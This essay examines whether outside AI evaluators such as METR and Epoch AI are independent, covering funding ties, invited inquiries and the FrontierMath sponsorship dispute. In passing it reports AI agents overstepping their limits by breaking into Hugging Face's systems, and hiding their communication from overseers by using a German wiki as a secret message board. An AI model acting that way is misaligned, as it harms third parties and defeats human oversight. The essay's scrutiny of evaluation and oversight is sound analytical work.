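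Bass argues that METR can't harm Anthropic without risking its own funding, because Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares and funds the organisations that support METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. His reply addresses personal enrichment but not the concern about METR, which is that the foundation would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

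The size of the holding is less certain. Protos reports that Forbes valued it at $500 million by November 2025 and later estimated the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. Bass presents this maximum as the actual value and says that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic among its private investments. If the $10.1 billion excludes the shares, adding them at $7.7 billion would make them about 43% of the portfolio.

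The funding link to METR is weaker than Bass suggests. Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving in its list of supporters, although the list is incomplete and some of the money in pooled funds could come from either. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. This is a narrow answer, because Coefficient Giving advises on grants that Good Ventures pays for. AVERI is outside Bass's argument but has a clearer connection, since it lists Coefficient Giving as a funder.

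Everything Bass says about METR's motives is inference. To see how strong the incentive might be, suppose a harsh METR report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%. A $7.7 billion holding would lose $77 million. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year, its annual giving would fall by about $3.9 million across all its causes. If 2% of that money would otherwise have reached METR, the report would cost METR about $77,000 a year. That would be a weak reason for an organisation that has just raised $71 million to soften a finding.

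A grantmaker could put much more pressure on METR by refusing to renew a large grant after a critical report. Shareholdings alone don't show that this has happened. Correspondence about the report, or a pattern of grants ending after criticism, would be much better evidence.

Bass also argues that the same donors profit from alarm about AI, because such alarm creates demand for evaluators and makes Anthropic's models seem powerful. On this view, METR might serve Anthropic by calling its models safe or by calling them dangerous. Reading METR's reports can't test this theory, because either conclusion would count as a sign of capture.

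*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) made a more careful case two days after Bass. It relies on METR's own disclosure about its staff's social ties to AI companies and its shared offices at Constellation. SE Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

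METR's policy of reducing conflicts and disclosing the rest is a partial answer to this argument. The field has so few qualified people that the rules accountants follow might leave nobody available to examine some developers. But disclosing a friendship only warns the reader. The evaluator still has to decide whether to write something that could embarrass a friend, and may give the friend's explanation more credit than a stranger's.

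Donors can influence an evaluator in a similar way without owning any shares. If a foundation's staff admire a developer's approach to safety, an evaluator hoping for another grant may hesitate to criticize that approach. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks might instead reward alarming findings, so their influence needn't favour the developer. An evaluator with many donors who disagree can more easily risk disappointing some of them, but it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

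## The case that evaluators invited by developers cannot be independent

Some critics think an evaluator that needs a developer's permission cannot be independent, whoever pays. They object to the arrangement and mostly don't accuse evaluators of dishonesty. Their objection applies as much to METR, which takes no fees, as to Apollo Research, which charges fees.

### The argument in steps

The developer chooses which evaluator to invite. It also has the final say on scope, because it can refuse any question. It can end the arrangement, or decline to repeat it, without giving a reason. It gains credibility from allowing an outside evaluation, sometimes regardless of what the evaluator found.

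A reader made this case in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an inquiry that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. The commenter argued that if OpenAI disliked what the investigators wrote, it could withdraw from the arrangement, limit their future access, stop their free tokens or leave them out of the next investigation. The commenter thought the investigators had done a great job and blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms.

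If this argument is right, an evaluator's own policies can't solve the problem. METR can refuse fees and Apollo can refuse payment by results, but neither can control whom a developer invites. Suppose five honest evaluators could examine the same model, and two of them would judge its safeguards inadequate. If the developer can guess from their earlier work which two these are, it can invite one of the other three. That evaluator's report would be honest, but the public would not learn that two of the five would have disagreed with it.

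Whether invited evaluators can be independent depends on what "independent" means. If it means that the developer has no control over the evaluation, then by definition they are not independent, however they behave. If it means that they report what they would have reported without depending on the developer, only evidence can show whether they are. Critics tend to show that evaluators lack the first kind of independence and then ask readers to distrust the findings, which requires showing that they lack the second kind.

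### Wildeford's comparison with an air-crash inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to examine part of what happened. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). He compared it to a plane-crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read thousands of pages of logs. He also said that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way, according to *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026).

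The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI note in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* that the board can subpoena evidence and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Its investigators don't need the manufacturer's goodwill to work on the next crash.

The comparison with air-crash investigation is strongest on scope, since few people would trust a crash report if the manufacturer had decided which parts of the flight to examine. Comparing the missing logs to destroyed wreckage is less fair, because Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs, so most of the record survived. Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas outsiders may see no sign of an incident inside an AI company. This makes a developer's control over scope more worrying, but also increases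 the value of being invited in.

Wildeford objects to the terms, so a longer inquiry with a wider scope might answer much of his complaint. David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, wants different investigators as well. He told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that groups like METR want to keep the company's goodwill. He called for dozens of people from organisations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company to investigate, with as much time and access as they need. In his view, better terms for METR would not be enough, because METR would still want OpenAI to invite it back.

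### The burden of proof

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, has a more radical objection, which is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Evaluators look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and the developer carries on unless they find it. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The adviser therefore thinks developers should have to show that their work is safe before continuing, instead of leaving the public to show that it is dangerous.

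Changing who bears the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when everyone accepts the same evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that an evaluation would detect the ability 60% of the time if present and would never raise a false alarm. If the evaluation finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4.3%. Under the present arrangement, the release goes ahead because nobody has shown a danger. If the developer had to show that the chance was below 1%, the same result would block the release. Meeting that standard would require an evaluation that detects the ability at least 91% of the time.

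The adviser also argues that evaluations can't do much good without laws that stop developers from releasing dangerous models, and knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked, postponed or constrained. Evaluators may even do harm, because people take their silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent, and because they draw money and attention away from campaigns for regulation. The adviser has recommended ControlAI to donors as an alternative to evaluators, and so has an interest in this argument.

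One reply is that evaluators didn't create this burden of proof. Where no law restricts a new technology, companies may sell it until someone persuades legislators to act, and that would still be true if METR closed. Another reply is that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. American drug regulation developed in stages, and Congress didn't require manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective, in addition to being safe, until 1962. Evaluators could be developing the tests that a similar change in AI law would need.

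It is also unclear what would count as proof of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations don't aim to designate any system as safe. If nobody can supply the proof, demanding it amounts to demanding a halt in development, which the adviser, who wants a ban on superintelligence, would welcome. But this dispute is separate from the one about independence, because even a well-funded public evaluator with every legal power could still search for dangers one model at a time while developers carried on.

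### Alarming results as publicity

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that even alarming evaluation results can help a developer because they imply that its model is powerful. For example, evidence of a worrying ability to plan and scheme supports OpenAI's claim to be approaching human-level AI. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant evaluators and the findings they feature in system cards.

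Leicht distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it is likely to do (its propensities). A headline that a model can deceive its users attracts almost as much attention if the model did so in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators have little incentive to study how often it happens. Leicht expects that the public will suspect evaluators of collaborating in developers' publicity, though he puts much of the blame on the media and commercial interests.

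Leicht also worries that people will get used to ignoring evaluation results. If a model is dangerous, its release is a scandal and evaluators should say so loudly. But if the finding matters only as a sign of where the technology is heading, dramatic coverage will make later warnings easier to dismiss. Leicht believed the models available when he wrote were in the second category. He wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to unrestricted release.

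Leicht's argument resembles Bass's theory that METR serves Anthropic whether it calls a model safe or dangerous, but it is easier to test because it concerns which results developers choose to publicize. Researchers could compare an evaluator's full results with those in the system card and launch publicity. If developers consistently featured impressive dangers and left out dull failures, that would be good evidence for his argument. The argument also weakens any simple claim that dependence makes reports milder.

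### The incremental reply

Defenders of invited evaluation can accept most of these facts but argue that without it, the public would usually get only the developer's own account. The inquiry at OpenAI is their best recent example. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) took no payment for it. According to Platformer, Cotra wrote that the attack had involved more agents and more message boards than people previously knew. A reader who promoted the LessWrong post to a wider audience acknowledged its limits but called it "much better than just having a first party report".

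The inquiry, though carried out by invitation, has also given new evidence to people who want stronger regulatory powers. Arnold and Llerena cite its findings in their case for a federal body that could investigate AI incidents and work with experts such as METR.

Smaller jobs build skills and set precedents. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's misuse experiments with that model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations. If legislators later make such investigations compulsory, people who have done one will know which records to demand.

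Evaluators have no legal right to better access. Nolan notes that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, and Arnold and Llerena say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate one. An evaluator that insists on full independence may therefore get no access. METR has also tried not to overstate its role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight".

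Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on developers. Buck, a Redwood researcher who posts under that name on LessWrong, says that losing its official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. That is a fair answer to the claim that every invited evaluator is afraid, but it doesn't apply to an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models.

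The weakest part of the reply is the claim that evaluators have no better option. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that METR had some bargaining power once people knew about the inquiry, and should have publicly withdrawn when OpenAI withheld important records. Evaluators who accept narrow terms may also lead other developers to think such terms are enough.

Outsiders can also sometimes investigate AI systems without an invitation. In September 2026 the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story. The collective could work from public edits, but it had to infer from visits to the site that OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI's internal records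 would have been much better evidence of this.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of invited evaluation disagree about whether developers should pay evaluators, but payment matters less to the critics. Wildeford and Krueger objected to an unpaid inquiry, and the ControlAI adviser complains that free testing spends charitable and public money on the developers' behalf. Researchers could test whether payment changes findings by giving paid and unpaid evaluators the same model, time and access. If the paid group's reports were consistently milder, that would count against Apollo's policy. Similar reports from both groups would support the policy, unless both were softening their findings to keep their access.

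Krueger and the defenders mainly disagree about whether access has that effect without payment. The ControlAI adviser says insiders privately admit they can't criticise developers publicly without losing access to the developers' models, but this evidence is anonymous and second-hand. Critics would have much stronger evidence if developers repeatedly stopped inviting evaluators after harsh reports. Continued invitations would help the defenders only a little, because a developer would also invite back an evaluator that had learned to avoid awkward subjects. A better test would compare evaluators' reports before a release with what researchers with no relationship to the developer find afterwards.

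Defenders also put more faith in disclosure. METR opens its gpt-oss review by disclosing that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post, so readers can allow for that. Critics answer that a warning doesn't supply the missing evidence. Buck distinguishes between two kinds of report. If evaluators publish the facts behind a conclusion, readers mainly have to trust them not to lie. If they write only that private evidence looks reassuring, readers have to trust their judgement as well, and disclosing a conflict gives readers a reason to doubt that judgement but no way to check it.

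An evaluator could instead give a developer a worse rating for withholding information. But Buck notes that some Google DeepMind staff found the website AI Lab Watch less credible when it marked Google down on security for disclosing little. To see whether disclosing an evaluation's limits works, researchers could count how often news stories, system cards and official documents repeat those limits when they cite the evaluation's findings. Most would have to repeat them for the defense of disclosure to hold.

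A limited inquiry can inform readers who know its limits but mislead those who don't. In the earlier example, someone who knows that the evaluation detects the dangerous ability 60% of the time will put the remaining risk at 4.3%, while someone who assumes it does so 95% of the time will put it at about 0.6%. At least one legislator, Representative Greg Casar, noticed the limits of the inquiry at OpenAI and wrote to the company that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". If other officials cited such inquiries as a reason not to legislate, that would support the ControlAI adviser's claim that evaluators crowd out regulation. The defenders' case would be stronger if a later investigation with full legal powers mostly added detail to what Wijk and colleagues found, and much weaker if it overturned their main conclusions.

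## What happened when OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's work for OpenAI is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what a paid evaluator promised with what happened next. In 2024, OpenAI paid Epoch to write FrontierMath and received most of the answers. OpenAI then announced a record score on the benchmark the same day its sponsorship became public. Epoch has since explained much of the contract and tested OpenAI's model itself.

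### From the commission to the apology

A model trained on a benchmark's problems may recall the answers instead of working them out. Epoch AI therefore asked more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems and kept almost all of the problems unpublished. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. A computer program can check each answer, which is often a whole number.

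The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch published its paper on the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a chart that put its score on the benchmark at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch released the fifth version of its paper the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

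In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch published a fuller clarification soon afterwards.

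Critics made four complaints, which are easy to run together:

- Epoch had not told the contributors who was paying.
- Readers of the paper had not known either.
- The sponsor had a copy of the test.
- Nobody outside OpenAI could yet check its score.

An honest score would not answer the contributors' complaint, and earlier disclosure would not have made the score easier to check.

### What OpenAI owned and what Epoch could say

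Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI owned all 300 commissioned problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problem statements.

Epoch kept the right to test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Google, for example, could learn its model's score but could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

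Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives a more exact count, made after Epoch added a harder set called Tier 4 to the original problems, which make up Tiers 1–3. The figures leave out 12 problems that Epoch has made public, and predate a correction in June 2026.

| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
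| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming the company as a sponsor. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Besiroglu said the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing that OpenAI had access to the problems.

However, Epoch AI says the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work.

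### The contributors and readers who did not know

According to The Decoder, most contributors believed that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them. They had signed non-disclosure agreements to prevent leaks, without knowing that OpenAI already had most of the problems.

Epoch accepted most of the blame, saying that many contributors were unaware of the sponsorship and that it should have told them more systematically. Besiroglu added that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with them. His explanation covers why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why it didn't tell every contributor that some AI company was paying. Even without OpenAI's name, mathematicians could then have asked what the company would receive and decided whether to take part.

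OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it wanted its role kept secret. It may have had an ordinary commercial reason, such as not wanting rivals to know how much it was investing in mathematics. But the secrecy also kept the mathematicians from objecting before the launch, when Epoch could still have refused the terms or set aside more problems.

Readers of the paper learned from the December footnote that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which could have meant a general grant or free computing. They learned only in January, after the publicity for o3, that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

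Epoch AI admitted that when it announced the partnership, it had not made clear who owned the benchmark and who had access to it. It had asked for permission to disclose the partnership before the first paper appeared, which suggests that it saw the need for disclosure. When permission did not arrive in time, it published the paper without the disclosure, and an evaluator with a finished product and a planned launch has strong reasons not to wait.

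Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer reports that Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch, any competitive advantage those arrangements had given it, and whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. The secrecy supports his demand for disclosure but doesn't establish his claim that OpenAI deliberately designed the presentation to exaggerate its progress.

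### How the sponsor could have used its copy

The most direct misuse would have been to train o3 on the problems and solutions. A written contract governed what Epoch could say about OpenAI, but Besiroglu said the agreement not to use these materials for training was verbal. Even a written agreement would have been hard to enforce, since Epoch couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data.

The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. OpenAI could have kept to it while using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it tested ten equally good versions on 180 problems, and each version had a 20% chance of solving any given problem. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the best of the ten would score nearly 25% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by almost five points,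 even though no version had trained on the problems.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that results are independent, which probably exaggerates the effect. Repeated use could also help a developer in ways that are harder to measure. For example, its researchers could learn which training methods improve mathematical reasoning. Some of this is legitimate use of a good test, but a score is less impressive when the developer has used the same problems to decide what to build and its rivals couldn't.

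OpenAI's reply went further than the verbal agreement. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This would rule out both training on the data and using it to choose between versions of the models. It was an employee's statement that outsiders could not check, but it was specific enough that a later leak or investigation could prove it false.

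There was also a reasonable case for giving a sponsor some access. A developer needs difficult tests to learn how capable its models are, and Epoch AI argued that working with industry makes the benchmark more useful. OpenAI also had reason to keep the test uncontaminated, because its researchers would learn little from testing a model that had memorised the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results.

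The economist Romer disagreed in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that Glazer was applying the norms of science, where someone caught lying may lose their career, to an industry where a short-lived lie can help a company win a market. If customers then have no good alternative, they may stay even after learning the truth. Romer's argument explains why reputation may not be enough to keep a developer honest, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied.

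### The holdout set that was not ready

A holdout set lets an evaluator check a developer's score on problems the developer couldn't have used. If a model scores 25% both on problems the developer has and on equally hard ones it doesn't have, there is little reason to suspect that access helped. A score of only 5% on the second group would be a serious warning that it did.

In his apology, Besiroglu said that a holdout set OpenAI had not seen "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had used the set. Epoch's later clarification described the set as nearly complete. Epoch therefore could not yet use the holdout set to check o3 when it offered the set as reassurance.

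The clarification revealed that OpenAI would also see the statements of the 50 problems. Romer thought this made the set a sham, since OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them. If each problem took an expert two days, at a hypothetical rate of $1,000 a day, solving all 50 would cost $100,000, which would probably not have deterred OpenAI.

His objection is right about a developer determined to cheat, but withholding the solutions would still prevent some accidents. An engineer could not unknowingly include an answer file in the training data if OpenAI never had the file. To get around the safeguard, several people would have to commission solutions and keep it secret.

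Fifty problems are also too few to settle small disagreements. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually solve between 7 and 18 of the 50. One that can solve 15% would usually solve between 3 and 12, so a result of 10 would fit either. The holdout set could have shown that o3 was far better than the earlier models, which scored 2%, but it couldn't have reliably distinguished a true score of 25% from one of 15%.

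Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, has a stronger safeguard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't hire people to solve those 20 in advance.

Even this protection weakens with use. To test a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, Epoch has to send the problems to those computers. For data security, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company instead of the developer's own service, which was possible because DeepSeek had released the model for others to run. With a closed model, Epoch depends on the developer not to store or study the questions, so the first test on a holdout set is the most trustworthy.

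### Epoch's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch found that the released model solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems, less than half of OpenAI's headline figure. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results to 18 April.

The two tests differed in several ways, so the gap between their scores is not evidence of cheating. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and the public version of o3 had less of it. With more, a model can follow a longer line of reasoning or compare several attempts.

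OpenAI had also published a lower score in December. Dataconomy (2025) reports that this score matched Epoch's 10%, and describes the public version as tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI probably promoted the best result it could get with a great deal of computing, while ordinary users received a model that performed closer to the lower score. Chen mentioned the settings, but many people would have remembered only the 25%.

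Epoch AI offered two further explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. It may also have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the larger set, the same model would have scored about 16% even if it failed the other 110. A different model or less computing would have to explain the rest of the fall to 10%.

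Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3. If he meant any version of o3, he was wrong, because Epoch could test the public model like any other customer. Such testing showed what performance users could get, but it couldn't confirm the 25% that OpenAI had reported for an earlier version run with more computing. Epoch was not involved in those December runs, so the 25% remained OpenAI's own claim.

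Epoch published the lower score before it had finished a commission from OpenAI for the harder problems that became Tier 4. If Epoch were willing to change its findings to please its sponsor, this would have been an obvious time to do it. One unwelcome result can't prove that payment never influences Epoch, but OpenAI's influence here is much easier to see in the delayed disclosure than in the score.

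### Whether evidence of training has appeared

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3, or any later model, on FrontierMath problems. Epoch's finding that the public o3 solved only about 10% of the problems is some evidence against it, because a model that had memorised most of the solutions should have been able to reproduce them without large amounts of computing. OpenAI could have changed the model between December and April in a way that weakened its memory, but that explanation is more complicated than the ones Epoch gave.

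Epoch has better evidence about later models because it compared their results on problems OpenAI has with their results on problems it held out from OpenAI. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, five of them in the held-out set, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports a larger difference for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't have. Epoch concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did unusually well on problems its developer had seen.

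GPT-5.4 Pro's results were mixed. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the held-out ones. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The smaller Tiers 1–3 group has only 53 problems, so the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way, and the result is consistent with either no advantage or a 20-point advantage.

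These comparisons also assume that the held-out problems are as difficult as the ones OpenAI has access to. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, which suggests that they may be easier, and this could partly hide an unfair advantage on the others. Comparing other developers' scores on the two groups would help to settle this, since those developers have access to neither. If, for example, Google's model did 30 points better on the held-out problems and OpenAI's did only 10 points better, the 20-point difference would suggest that access had helped OpenAI.

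Researchers could also use mistakes in the benchmark to check whether OpenAI had trained a model on it. Where Epoch's original solution was wrong, they could see whether the model had given the same wrong answer. One match would be weak evidence, since a model might independently make the same error as the problem's author. Repeated matches, mainly on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, would be much harder to explain without such training.

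### Epoch's new rules and its current income

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its recent reports on OpenAI's models do this well. The GPT-5.4 results, for instance, list how many problems and solutions OpenAI has next to the scores. In 2024, readers could not have learned from the paper that OpenAI had any such access.

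Epoch AI worked under better terms when xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and supplied free computing. Epoch says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, though it may have deserved a somewhat higher score because technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. Still, a paying client received a poor public result, and readers could learn who had paid for the test.

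Epoch continues to work for the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three projects for OpenAI. The two from 2026 are an audit of FrontierMath's data and access to a program that checks solutions to unsolved problems. Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025 and for an evaluation of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath in 2026. Epoch also lists a small pilot for Anthropic and work for the EU AI Office, METR and several investment firms.

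When choosing such work, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It says it cares deeply about this, but presents it as one of several considerations and does not promise to refuse every project without it. It prefers projects with public results but allows exceptions, such as confidential advice to governments.

The list gives amounts for most large donations but not for paid work, and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a repeat client, but not how much income Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

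Donations may matter more to Epoch than OpenAI's business. Epoch says it relies mainly on donors, and it lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI's business, but it would be in serious difficulty without Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 in March 2025 specifically to improve FrontierMath, so the benchmark no longer depended on OpenAI alone.

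### The corrected benchmark and today's scores

Errors in the benchmark emerged in 2026 as a more basic problem than sponsorship. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number grew after human checks, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

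These errors affected every developer's model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's money caused them. But they show a drawback of keeping a test private. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* had argued in 2025 that the public couldn't interpret the scores without seeing the problems. Publishing the problems would have let thousands of mathematicians check them for mistakes, but it would also have let every developer train on them. Readers of a private benchmark have to trust its maker to find the mistakes and keep the problems secret.

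OpenAI probably paid for some of this correction. Epoch's list of paid work includes a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026, though Epoch doesn't say that this audit produced the new version. It is reasonable for OpenAI to pay to fix maths problems it owns, but it could benefit if the reviewers mainly looked for errors that had cost its models points. Early results do not suggest such favouritism. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores generally rose across models and that the rankings changed little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%.

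OpenAI's 25% score for o3 is now mainly of historical interest. By October 2025, Epoch AI had seen a model reach 29% in a single run, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 in 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which fits 40 correct answers out of 41 private problems. OpenAI has only some of those problems, so Epoch would have had to take part in a test on all 41. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranks Astra first in mathematics on an index that combines many benchmarks.

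With scores this high, Tier 4 no longer distinguishes well between the best models, and Epoch has turned to problems that no mathematician has solved. In January 2026, it introduced one set of these, Open Problems, in its *FrontierMath*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot. The problems are public, but Epoch charges for the programs that check proposed solutions. It promises to offer access to these programs uniformly and to give no company exclusive rights. If a model solves a problem, the buyer must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor.

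In September 2026, Epoch added a separate set of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A sponsor can't obtain the answers to unsolved problems in advance because nobody has them, but a developer can still gain an advantage by spending more time and computing power on the problems.

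## Whether payment changes what evaluators find

Epoch AI published a low score for o3 while OpenAI was its client, but one case can't show how payment usually affects evaluators. No study appears to have compared paid and unpaid evaluations of the same models. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* called for research on when, why and how evaluators can be swayed.

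One obstacle to measuring the effect of payment is the small number of evaluations. Suppose unpaid evaluators report a serious concern in 50% of their evaluations and paid evaluators in 40%. Researchers would need nearly 400 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 outside evaluations in total.

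Most contracts are also private, so researchers often can't tell which evaluators were paid, or how much. Even if they could, paid and unpaid evaluators would be hard to compare, because developers choose whom to pay and give different evaluators different access. A paid evaluator's milder report might reflect a shorter test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes recording some of these differences by noting who controls the computing power, the access to models and the publication of results. In its scheme, a team that designs and publishes its own evaluation has only partial control if someone else can withdraw the infrastructure.

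There is often no agreed right answer, so if a paid evaluator calls a safeguard adequate and an unpaid one calls it weak, their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a captured evaluator that gives developers extra leaderboard entries and an early look at how it will weigh the scores. In the runs that used language models, one simulated developer gained about eight percentage points of share on average, while putting slightly less of its effort into safety. It gained because it was best placed to fill the extra entries. This mechanism is plausible, but it follows from the rules of the simulation. The researchers also sketched a study of benchmark sponsorship, which would address payment more directly, but they have not run it.

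*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites work in which third parties often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. Developers frequently used nonstandard prompts, which could explain much of the gap. These results are a good reason to want outside evaluation, but they don't separate evaluators who charge developers from those who refuse payment.

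Commercial ties raise a similar question about private leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, which are also its customers. A company that sells training data to a developer has an incentive to write tests that suit that developer's models. To show that Scale AI acted on this incentive, researchers would have to find that its customers' models did better on its tests than on comparable tests by others.

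### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

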